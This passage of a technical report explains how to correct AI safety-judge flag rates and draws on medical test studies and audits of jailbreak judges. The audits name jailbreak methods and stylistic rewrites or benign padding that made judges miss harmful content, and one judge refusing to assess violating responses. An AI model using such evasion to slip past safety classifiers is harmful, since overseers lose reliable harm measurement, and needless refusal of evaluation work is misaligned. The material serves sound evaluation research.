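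Confidence intervals also need care when the judge makes few errors. Before computing theirs, Lee and colleagues add one correct verdict and one error to each class of validation items, a standard adjustment for small samples. In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But the simulated judges had error rates of 10% and 30%. At those rates, one extra error among a hundred items makes little difference. Here, the adjustment raises the number of false flags from two to three and moves the centre of the interval from 2.0% to about 1.2%.

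### When human labels alone do better

A team that can collect 6,500 labels could instead have people label a random sample of live traffic and count the harmful items. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats this, assuming unlimited verdicts and a validation set drawn at random from the same traffic. In effect, the squared correlation between label and verdict must exceed one half. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity meets this condition only if the harm rate is between 17% and 83%. At a harm rate of 2%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above 98%, but a judge with 99.9% specificity could meet the condition with only 60% sensitivity.

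None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition when estimating how often people preferred one particular model, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Another test ranked six models by win rate in 100 random splits of the Arena data. With 10% of the pairs used for validation, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked all six correctly in 86% of splits, and the corrected estimates did so in 46%. With 40% used for validation, the corrected estimates were right in 75% of splits and the raw verdicts in 61%. For Gemini-3-Flash, a more biased judge, the raw verdicts never gave the right order, and the corrected estimates did so in 37% of splits.

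If people do label a random subset of traffic, there are better ways to use the verdicts. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference then has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. A tuned version, which adjusts how much weight the verdicts get, has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. Their formulas give the number of random labels that "everything else" needs if it is to add only 0.2 points to the overall standard error:

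| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 2,000 |
| Human labels alone | 800 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 720 |

The judge saves the team 80 labels out of 800. Its verdicts are poorly correlated with harm in this stratum, where about four fifths of its flags are false alarms. Among explicit requests, the squared correlation is 0.59, so the tuned method would cut the number of labels by 59%.

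The comparison is even worse for Rogan–Gladen when the work of collecting labels is included. To collect 6,500 benign items from this stratum of live traffic, reviewers would have to read about 6,530 random conversations, about 33 of which would be harmful. Counting the harmful conversations gives an estimate that contributes 0.07 points to the overall standard error, a third of what the Rogan–Gladen estimate contributes, and requires no assumption about the judge.

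A validation set can serve for many months if the judge's accuracy stays the same, whereas a random sample measures only one month's traffic. A standard error of 0.2 points takes about 15,000 validation labels with the best allocation across the three strata, or about 2,800 human labels each month with no judge. The validation set therefore takes fewer labels in total from the sixth monthly estimate onward. The correction is also more useful for trends than for levels, because an error in the estimated specificity shifts every month's estimate by nearly the same amount and mostly cancels when the team compares one month with the next.

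### Strata based on the judge's confidence

Shen and colleagues instead reduce noise by keeping each stratum's sensitivity and false-alarm rate within ranges learned from the human labels. The ranges are 75% credible intervals, which constrain the fit loosely when there are few labels and more tightly as labels accumulate.

They tested the method on three collections of real text, dividing each into three equal-sized strata by the judge's confidence, and give their main results for two of them. On SafeRLHF, which has human safety labels for chatbot responses, the constraints alone lowered mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best alternative. Adding strata raised the gain to about 30% when labels were scarce. On a set of toxic comments, used to estimate a classifier's error rate, the gains were 9% and 23%. A team would normally need 43% more labels to get a 30% reduction.

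In simulations with two strata, the extra gain from stratifying was largest when the judge's accuracy differed between them. The strata had failure rates of 40% to 60%, and the judge's sensitivity was never below 85%. Shen and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when the labelled sample contains few items of the rarer class. They also show that if the constraints are slightly wrong, the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data.

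All these tests drew the labelled and unlabelled items from the same distribution, as the method assumes, so the 30% figure measures precision and not how well the results transfer to a different distribution.

### How many strata, and where the labels should go

Splitting a stratum in two leaves the variance from specificity roughly unchanged if both halves have the same specificity and the benign labels are divided between them in proportion to benign traffic. The denominator, Se_k + Sp_k − 1, limits the number of strata. Suppose "everything else" has only ten harmful validation items. The judge flags five of them on average, but about 5% of the time it flags two or fewer. If it flags two, the estimated sensitivity is 20% and the estimated overall harm rate is 2.6% instead of 2.0%. If it flags none, the denominator is negative and the estimate is meaningless. Each stratum therefore needs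 enough harmful items to show that the judge flags them clearly more often than benign ones. If the team can't get enough, it has to merge the stratum with a similar one or borrow information from the others.

Partial pooling is the usual way to borrow. It moves each stratum's measured rate towards the average of all the strata, and moves it furthest where data are thinnest. A simple version adds a number s of imaginary items to each stratum, which behave like the average:

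pooled Se_k = (harmful items flagged in k + s × average sensitivity) / (harmful items in k + s)

The average sensitivity of the three strata is 68%. With s = 10 and two flags out of ten, the pooled sensitivity is 44%, and the estimated harm rate falls from 2.6% to 2.1%. A hierarchical model pools in the same way but estimates s from how much the strata differ. That estimate is based on little information with three strata and much more with sixty.

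Pooling specificity is riskier than pooling sensitivity. The judge's false-alarm rate is 1% in "everything else", but the average over the three strata is 5.3%. With two false flags among 200 benign items, adding the same ten imaginary items at that average raises the stratum's estimated false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, which lowers the estimated overall harm rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. The largest stratum should therefore keep its own specificity, but its sensitivity can be pooled a fair amount because it matters far less there.

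The same imbalance determines how best to allocate labels. The formula gives the smallest variance when the number of benign labels in each stratum is proportional to w_k(1 − π_k)·√(Sp_k(1 − Sp_k))/(Se_k + Sp_k − 1) and the number of harmful labels is proportional to w_kπ_k·√(Se_k(1 − Se_k))/(Se_k + Sp_k − 1). For the chatbot, this puts 66% of all labels on benign items in "everything else", 23% on benign fiction, 6% on benign explicit requests, and 5% on harmful items of any kind. Harm-rich validation sets have nearly the reverse allocation, and are better suited to finding which kinds of harm the judge misses than to estimating how much harm there is.

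Lee and colleagues offer a simpler rule for dividing labels between the two classes. The ratio of benign to harmful labels is the odds against a flag multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the judge's two error rates. In their simulations, this rule gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split. But it uses the flag rate in place of the harm rate, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. In the "everything else" stratum, it recommends 11 benign labels for each harmful one, whereas the full formula gives 40. Their procedure also estimates the error rates from a pilot of ten items per class, and in this stratum nine in ten such pilots would contain no false flags.

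Shen and colleagues divide labels among strata without a pilot. Each stratum's share is proportional to its traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of the label, which they estimate from the judge's confidence. If the confidence scores were accurate, this rule would give 53% of the labels to "everything else", 28% to fiction and 19% to explicit requests. This division is best for counting harm directly from human labels, but it gives the smaller strata too many labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the rule doesn't account for how much a small error in specificity matters where harm is rare.

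## What studies of medical tests show

The simulations changed only what their designers chose to change, whereas doctors have tried the same medical tests on very different groups of patients. There is plenty of evidence on how much sensitivity and specificity differ between populations, but little on how much of the difference is explained by measured characteristics such as severity.

### Accuracy and prevalence in 6,909 studies

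The largest analysis, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), used 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews of medical research. Each study compared a test with a reference standard, the accepted way of establishing who has the disease. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers divided the studies into quarters by how common the disease was. They then fitted separate regression models to the log odds of sensitivity and of specificity, with a baseline for each meta-analysis and adjustments for the kind of disease, kind of test, setting and risk of bias.

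The odds ratios below compare the odds of a correct result with those in the lowest quarter. The last two columns apply them to an invented test.

| Prevalence quarter | Odds ratio, sensitivity | Odds ratio, specificity | Sensitivity of invented test | Specificity of invented test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 | 82% | 87% |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 | 84% | 85% |
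| Highest | 1.47 | 0.47 | 85% | 81% |

Changes of this size can more than double a corrected harm rate. The first judge in this report had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so a flag rate of 6.7% gave a corrected harm rate of 2.0%. If its accuracy changed by the same odds ratios from the highest quarter to the lowest, sensitivity would fall to 86%, specificity would rise to 97.6%, and the same flag rate would give a corrected harm rate of 5.1%.

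The direction of the association is better established than its size. In a second analysis, Murad and colleagues fitted sensitivity and specificity together within each meta-analysis and pooled the results. The directions were the same as in the main analysis, but the pooled coefficient for specificity implies that a ten-point rise in prevalence more than halves the odds of a correct negative result. In the main analysis, going from a prevalence of 25% or less to one above 75% multiplied those odds by 0.28, a much weaker effect per percentage point.

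They also excluded case–control studies, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. A harm-rich validation set is usually built the same way, so the odds ratios can't be used to correct for it.

### Why accuracy may change with prevalence

Case mix is one explanation. The pattern that Murad and colleagues found is the spectrum effect that Usher-Smith and colleagues describe as typical.

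A change of threshold would produce the same pattern. A radiologist who expects to find disease may call a faint shadow positive, which catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. A judge that reads each conversation separately, with the same prompt, gets no information about how common harm is in the batch. The people who label the validation set know roughly how common it is, and may change their threshold after a long run of harmful conversations.

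Errors in the reference standard can produce the pattern even if the test's accuracy never changes. For example, a judge might have a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95% everywhere, while reviewers mislabel 5% of harmful items and 5% of benign ones, independently of the judge's mistakes.

| True harm rate in the labelled set | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
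| 50% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 94.8% |

At a harm rate of 5%, half of the items that reviewers label harmful are really benign. The judge correctly leaves most of these unflagged, but each of those correct decisions counts as a miss.

Reweighting by stratum corrects for a change in case mix but not for a shift in a reviewer's threshold. In the last example, it would correct for a change in the judge that never happened. Murad and colleagues could not separate these explanations, partly because only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed spectrum effects and only seven compared subgroups by prevalence.

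### The same tests before and after referral

Disease is usually more common among patients referred to a specialist than among those a family doctor sees. A test is usually expected to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral than after it. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, checked this for 13 tests, using 156 studies from nine systematic reviews. The median prevalence was 19% before referral and 32% after it.

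None of the 13 tests followed the expected pattern. Seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity before referral, which is the exact opposite. The sizes varied as much as the directions:

| Test and condition | Sensitivity before referral, compared with after | Specificity before referral, compared with after |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for influenza A | 21 points higher | 1 point lower |
| Mini-mental state examination for dementia | 10 points higher | 7 points lower |
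| Antigen test for streptococcal throat infection | Similar | Similar |
| Faecal calprotectin for bowel disease, at the lower cut-off | 7 points lower | 19 points lower |
| Ultrasound for sinusitis | 22 points lower | 7 points lower |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. For example, sensitivity was 3 to 30 points higher before referral for all seven signs and symptoms in the comparison, but the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped for all except loss of smell in COVID-19.

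Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest a different explanation for each group of tests. Family doctors may call a suspicious mole positive more readily because a missed melanoma is so serious. Ultrasound may miss more sinusitis before referral because the disease is milder and the examiners have less experience. Vijfschagt and colleagues could not measure how much these factors mattered because the original studies described their patients and methods poorly. No study had tested the same patients in both settings.

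The two analyses are compatible, because an average over hundreds of meta-analyses can hide tests that show the opposite pattern, and most of the studies in earlier analyses came from hospitals. But given the result, a team that finds less harm in live traffic than in its validation set can't adjust its figures on the assumption that the judge's sensitivity has fallen and its specificity has risen.

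### One infection in two countries

*Helicobacter pylori* is a bacterium that infects the stomach. Pathologists can look for it in stained stomach lining under a microscope, or laboratories can use a more sensitive test for its DNA. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* compares the two methods in patients with indigestion, taking the DNA result as the truth. Microscopy detected 100 of 104 infections (96%) in Portugal and 63 of 95 (66%) in Mozambique.

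Prevalence did not predict this gap, as it was similar in both groups, with 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans infected. The same pathologists read the samples from both countries. Earlier treatment can make an infection hard to see by leaving few bacteria, but excluding patients who reported treatment widened the gap to 98% versus 64%.

The most likely explanation is that the Mozambican infections were milder. Of the infections found under the microscope, 5 of 100 in Portugal and 13 of 63 in Mozambique were mild. But nobody could grade the infections the microscope missed, so sensitivity for mild infections is unknown.

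The grading would explain the most if every missed infection were mild. In that case, the microscope found 5 of 9 mild infections in Portugal and all of the heavier ones, and 45 of the 95 infections in Mozambique were mild. Reweighting the Portuguese sensitivities to that mix predicts a sensitivity of 79% for Mozambique, so the grading accounts for at most 17 of the 30 points. The remaining 13 could come from differences within the "mild" grade, or from chance, because the Portuguese figure for mild infections is based on nine patients.

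### Smears read with and without the patient's history

The French smear-test data show how much the reader's expectations can matter. Pathologists first read each smear in the ordinary way, with access to the woman's history. Two others then read it blind, and an independent expert settled any disagreement that remained after a further look. Elie and Coste give the smear's accuracy for both readings:

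| Reading | Sensitivity, screening | Sensitivity, referral clinic | Specificity, screening | Specificity, referral clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 93% | 94% | 60% |
| Blind | 75% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Blind reading reduced the difference in specificity between the two settings from 34 points to 15, and the difference in sensitivity from 23 points to 14. Both readings covered the same women, so case mix can't explain the reduction. Knowing that a woman had been referred for an abnormal smear probably made pathologists readier to call the next one abnormal. Some of the reduction may instead come from having two readers, which the blind reading also introduced.

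HPV status is the obvious candidate to explain the remaining differences, because the smear's sensitivity was 95% in infected women and 64% in the rest. For HPV status alone to explain the ordinary reading's gap in sensitivity, about 81% of the diseased women in screening would have to be uninfected, compared with about 6% in the referral clinic. When Elie and Coste put HPV status, age and setting into one regression, setting still had a clear effect on accuracy in both readings. A laboratory that measured accuracy in the referral clinic by HPV status and age, and reweighted it to women in screening, would therefore still have got the wrong accuracy for screening.

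In the blind reading, setting had no independent effect on the likelihood ratios, so Elie and Coste would not call its effect there a spectrum bias. But setting still affected sensitivity and specificity, which are needed to estimate prevalence.

### Removing the borderline cases

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, deliberately made a validation set too easy and measured the effect. They selected 856 blood samples from a survey of 4,185 people in a German county. About half of the samples were positive on at least one of three antibody tests. They weighted the results to represent the whole survey. Their reference standard measured how far a sample could be diluted and still block half of the infection in a cell culture. Samples with a value of 20 or more counted as positive.

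They then dropped the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, which left 615 that were clearly positive or clearly negative. They had fixed these limits in advance and ran the comparison only once.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Developer's own sensitivity | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
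| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 96% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

Three of the four tests gained 6 to 11 percentage points in sensitivity, and the figures for clear-cut cases were close to those the developers had published. Early in the pandemic, most of the developers' samples came from people with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and from people who gave blood before the virus existed.

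Specificity hardly changed, which limits the error in a prevalence estimate. Einhauser and colleagues give 8.6% as the share of people in their population with antibodies. If that is the true rate, correcting the YHLO test's results with the accuracies measured on clear-cut samples gives 7.7%. An AI judge's estimate could easily be further off, because benign cases that resemble the ones it should flag may be far more common than borderline negative blood samples were here.

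Part of the gain may also come from removing errors in the reference standard. Measurement error can put a sample with a value near 20 on the wrong side of the cutoff, and a correct antibody test result then counts as wrong. Dropping the borderline samples removes these errors along with the hard cases.

### Does reweighting predict what happens in screening?

None of these studies used stratum accuracies to predict a test's accuracy in a new population and then checked the prediction. Galleri, a blood test for many cancers, offers a chance to do so. Its maker, GRAIL, which also produced the simulation of a transported cancer test, has data on Galleri from a case–control study and from screening.

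*Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (2021) reported the case–control results. The study included 2,823 people with cancer and 1,254 without, according to *Re*, a commentary by Rossi and Stewart. The review *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* gives the test's sensitivity as 16.8% at stage I, 40.4% at stage II, 77.0% at stage III and 90.1% at stage IV. Overall sensitivity was 51.5%, and specificity was 99.5%.

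*Safety and Performance Results From PATHFINDER 2, a Registrational Study* (Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports results for people aged 50 or over with no suspicion of cancer. Of 32,007 people whose cancer status was known after 12 months, 440 had received a cancer diagnosis. The test had flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 39.3%, 12 percentage points lower than in the case–control study.

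To check whether stage explains the drop, one could weight the four stage sensitivities by the stage mix of those 440 cancers and see whether the result is near 39%. No such comparison seems to have been published, and the PATHFINDER 2 slides don't give enough detail to make one. They give partial stages for the cancers the test found, but for the 267 it missed, they give only how many of a subset of 104 were at stage I. If recurrent cancers had the same stage mix as new ones, and every detected cancer outside stages I to III was at stage IV, the reweighted sensitivity could be anything from 32% to 69%, so stage might explain all of the drop or none of it.

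Even with complete stages, other differences would complicate the comparison:

- **Cancer type.** Without breast and prostate cancers, sensitivity in screening was 54.9% instead of 39.3%. Weighting by stage alone would miss a change in the mix of types.
- **How people found the cancers.** In the case–control study, patients already had a diagnosis. In PATHFINDER 2, a positive result led to scans and other investigations, while a missed cancer counted only if symptoms, routine screening or luck revealed it within a year. Missed cancers that stayed hidden don't count, so 39.3% may be too high.
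- **When doctors determined the stage.** A cancer that the test missed at stage I could have reached stage II by the time anyone diagnosed it.
- **The test itself.** GRAIL changed the test between an earlier screening study and PATHFINDER 2, according to Fierce Biotech's *ESMO*, so the version in PATHFINDER 2 may also differ from the one in the case–control study.

CancerSEEK, a rival blood test from Johns Hopkins University, doesn't provide a cleaner check. *Using cfDNA and ctDNA as Oncologic Markers* gives its case–control sensitivity as 43%, 73% and 78% at stages I, II and III, but the later screening study of 10,006 women used an early version of the test that lacked the machine-learning improvements.

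### The correction applied to PATHFINDER 2

The published totals do allow a simpler check of what the Rogan–Gladen correction would have given with unadjusted case–control accuracies. The test flagged 287 people (0.90%), and the true rate of diagnosed cancer was 1.37%.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5% (case–control) | 99.5% (case–control) | 0.78% |
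| 39.3% (screening) | 99.5% (case–control) | 1.02% |
| 51.5% (case–control) | 99.64% (screening) | 1.05% |
| 39.3% (screening) | 99.64% (screening) | 1.37% |

With the case–control figures, the estimate is more than 40% too low. Correcting the 12-point error in sensitivity improves the estimate slightly less than correcting the 0.14-point error in specificity.

*Can Circulating Tumor DNA Support a Successful Screening Test*, a critique of the technology, called the specificity of 99.5% impressive if it held up in screening. It did hold up, at 99.64%, which is clinically the same and within the limits of chance. Among the 1,254 controls, 99.5% means about six false alarms, and 99.64% would mean between four and five. That difference of fewer than two false alarms was enough to move the estimated cancer rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Even perfect reweighting by stage would not correct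 this error, because people without cancer have no stage.

Even if fuller data showed that stage and cancer type account for all the lost sensitivity of GRAIL's test, it wouldn't follow that prompt type and subject are enough to account for changes in an AI judge's accuracy. HPV status is a useful stratum for smears because the virus changes the cells that pathologists look at. To find the features that affect a judge's accuracy, a team has to compare its verdicts with human labels.

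## What human-labelled audits of AI judges show

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots, with a classifier that decides whether a response complies with the request. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran this classifier on 596 completions from its own validation set, and it caught 97% of those that people had labelled harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tried it on responses from a different benchmark. It caught 88% of the harmful ones, and 64% after the same responses were rewritten as stories.

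Reweighting can correct for differences like these only if the strata capture their causes. Dividing the items by harm category, the obvious choice, may not be enough, because a judge's accuracy within a category can also depend on which model wrote the response, how the user obtained it and its writing style.

### Five attacks on four models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits AI judges that decide whether a jailbreak attempt got a model to comply with a harmful request. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B) using five methods (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). People rated the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters ignored whether the content was correct, so instructions that would never work could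 still count as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labelled responses as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 elsewhere. The second figure is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and labellers on the Labelbox platform labelled the other 4,272. The paper also lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are evidently swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports that responses became rarer at each step from 1 to 5.

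To compare judges fairly, the researchers drew a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each pairing of attack and model. Guessing would be right half the time, and many of the judges scored close to that. Accuracy varied between attacks, individual requests and HarmBench's semantic categories, which include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's responses, for example, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

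The most important result for reweighting is that an attack's effect on the judge's accuracy depends on the model attacked. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 58% of Gemma 27B's responses to direct prompting and 45% of Llama's, for which direct prompting was among the hardest methods to judge. A team therefore can't measure the judge's accuracy for each attack on one model and apply those figures to another model.

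The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is Se + Sp − 1. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), so the denominator equals 2 × accuracy − 1. It is 0.16 for Gemma, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs about six times. For Llama it is −0.10, which means the classifier flagged harmless responses more often than harmful ones.

Chance may explain part of the gap, which the paper picked out from many comparisons. If the 2,746 responses were spread evenly over the 20 pairings, each accuracy would be based on about 137 responses, and a 13-point difference would be about twice its standard error. More labels would settle this, but six harm categories, five attacks and four models make 120 strata, so even this audit averages only about 12 harmful responses per stratum.

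The paper also offers a set of 41 requests that the judges handle relatively well, with average accuracy rising to 70%. This set may help someone designing a benchmark, but a team can't drop the hard conversations from its live traffic.

### The first judge's filter

People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Most attempts fail, so labelling the rest would have been expensive, but without those labels the audit can't identify harm that StrongREJECT missed. Labelling only flagged responses also changes how accurate the other four judges appear.

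Suppose there are 500 harmful and 9,500 benign responses, and one judge flags 400 of the harmful ones and 475 of the benign ones. A second judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% over all 10,000 responses. Because the two judges respond to similar cues, the second also flags 380 of the 400 harmful responses and half of the 475 benign ones that the first flagged. An audit that covered only the first judge's flags would therefore estimate the second judge's sensitivity at 95% and its specificity at 50%.

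The near-chance accuracies therefore describe the judges' performance on responses that a similar judge had already rated harmful. On unfiltered responses, Eiras and colleagues found accuracies of 83% for the HarmBench classifier and 92% for LlamaGuard-3. The StrongREJECT filter may also have produced some of the interaction between attack and model, because it could have let through different kinds of mistakes, or a different mix of harm categories, for each attack-model pair.

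The filter also limits the paper's correction for inflated attack success rates, which multiplies each rate by the judge's precision. In the paper's lead example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. For a rate counted over responses, flag rate times precision equals π·Se, the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged. The corrected rate therefore leaves out harmful responses the judge missed, and ranks attacks correctly only if the judge flags a similar share of the harmful responses under each attack.

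Adding judges doesn't replace the missing labels. For several requests, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

### The same content in another style

Eiras and colleagues isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 safe responses as a bullet-point list, as news and as a story. People labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The mix of harm categories also stayed the same, since each rewrite still answered the same request.

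The last column below applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, using each judge's original accuracies, to hypothetical traffic made up entirely of stories, 2% of them harmful.

| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, stories | Specificity, original | Specificity, stories | Corrected harm rate (truth: 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% | −10.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% | −13.7% |
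| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% | 9.0% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% | −5.1% |

Reweighting by harm category would not correct these errors, because the judges' accuracy changed within the categories. Style can serve as a stratum, though, since every live item has a style.

The size of the errors is uncertain. Each response counts for two percentage points, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point loss of sensitivity means it missed 12 more responses, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the last column depends mainly on specificity, which changed by only three or four responses for each judge. The other styles mattered less. Bullet points made little difference to sensitivity, and the news style raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from 12% to 24% but hardly affected the other three judges.

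Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to fool the judges. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, flagged nothing under two of the attacks, "Append Long Benign" and "Prepend + Append Benign", so no correction was possible.

### Newer judges

These four judges are small classifiers released by 2024, but newer audits find similar instability. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, compared judges with reference labels in seven risk categories, on both plain queries and transformed versions of them. Disagreement with the labels was higher on the transformed queries in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. This suggests that accuracy within a category depends on how users phrase their requests. However, a disagreement rate combines misses and false alarms, so it can rise because more of the responses are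 harmful, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general-purpose models judge the safety of the same responses in six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched across languages 80% of the time on advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, compared with 94% on violence and similar harms. If a translation preserves the meaning, two conflicting verdicts can't both be right, but the study had no human labels to show which was wrong. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate either. GPT-4o mini's verdicts on regulated advice and automated decisions matched 100% of the time because it gave every response the same verdict.

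Recent models can also have false-positive rates too high for measuring rare harm. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judges on conversations with AI companions. The false-positive rate was 26% for GPT-5.4, about the same as for the much older GPT-4o. It was 23% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% to 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If 2% of conversations were harmful, even a 6% rate would produce about three false positives for every true positive.

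A judge's errors also depend on its prompt. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the judge Fanar missed 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt that contained no examples, and 20 with another. With a few examples in the prompt, it missed about five for every false alarm. A team that edits its judge's prompt therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy again.

Another judge in that benchmark often refused to assess the violating responses because of its safety filter. A team that drops these refusals loses a disproportionate number of harmful items. It could instead count a refusal as a separate verdict and use the confusion-matrix correction.

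### Mild and ambiguous cases

Severity seems to affect real judges as the threshold model predicts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with clinicians who rated how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. The judge and the clinicians agreed more when the clinicians considered the user's risk imminent than when they considered it lower, although the study advises caution about its stratified results. Unlike the severity of a harmful response, a user's risk level exists whether the chatbot responds well or badly, so a team could use it to define strata if they could assess it reliably.

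*WER is Unaware* (2025) used a judge to grade the clinical impact of speech-recognition errors in 50 cases. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 95% for errors with no impact, 85% for significant impact and 77% for minimal impact. One clinician scored 80% on the minimal-impact cases, but another scored 29%. Human labels, like the judge's, may therefore be less reliable in a mild stratum, and some apparent judge errors there may be labelling errors.

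### One calibration set for two models

A company that updates its chatbot but keeps its old validation set assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions' responses. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that fine-tuned judges struggled with responses from newer, stronger models. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, though the evidence is from outside safety.

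Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Judges then read the models' reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels, with "correct" as the positive class. Fiedler estimated each judge's accuracy on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used that estimate to correct the results for both models on the rest.

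In biology, the judge Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both, at 40% and 35%. These are the resulting estimates of how many questions each model answered correctly:

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, accuracy measured on Qwen only | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
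| Rogan–Gladen, accuracy measured on each model | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, labels from each model | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction, and its 95% interval, from −49 to −19 points, wrongly put Gemma behind. Measuring the judge's accuracy on each model separately removed this false certainty, but Gemma's interval then ran from 0% to 100% because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval of 9 to 20 points excluded the true lead.

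Fiedler derives the error that a shared correction causes. In terms of a harm rate π, with Se and Sp measured on the validation set and Se′ and Sp′ as the true values in deployment, it is

error = [π·(Se′ − Se) − (1 − π)·(Sp′ − Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

About three quarters of Gemma's answers were correct, so the judge's lower sensitivity caused most of the error. When harm is rare, imperfect specificity causes most of the error instead.

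An audit with human safety labels shows how this can happen with harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, one written with memory and one without.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to the annotator | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
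| Flagged by the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 83% |

A team that used the judge's accuracy without memory to correct its flag rate with memory would estimate a harm rate of 32.0%. The true rate was 20.7%, so the correction would remove very little of the excess in the raw flag rate of 33.6%. With memory, the judge became slightly better at catching harm, but nearly all of the error came from additional false alarms.

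To detect such problems, Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each evaluated model, with a confidence interval for the difference between models. In biology, that interval excluded zero, which clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics, it included zero for both judges, even though the shared correction wrongly put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind Qwen. The two models were almost level, but the confidence intervals for the corrected gap excluded zero.

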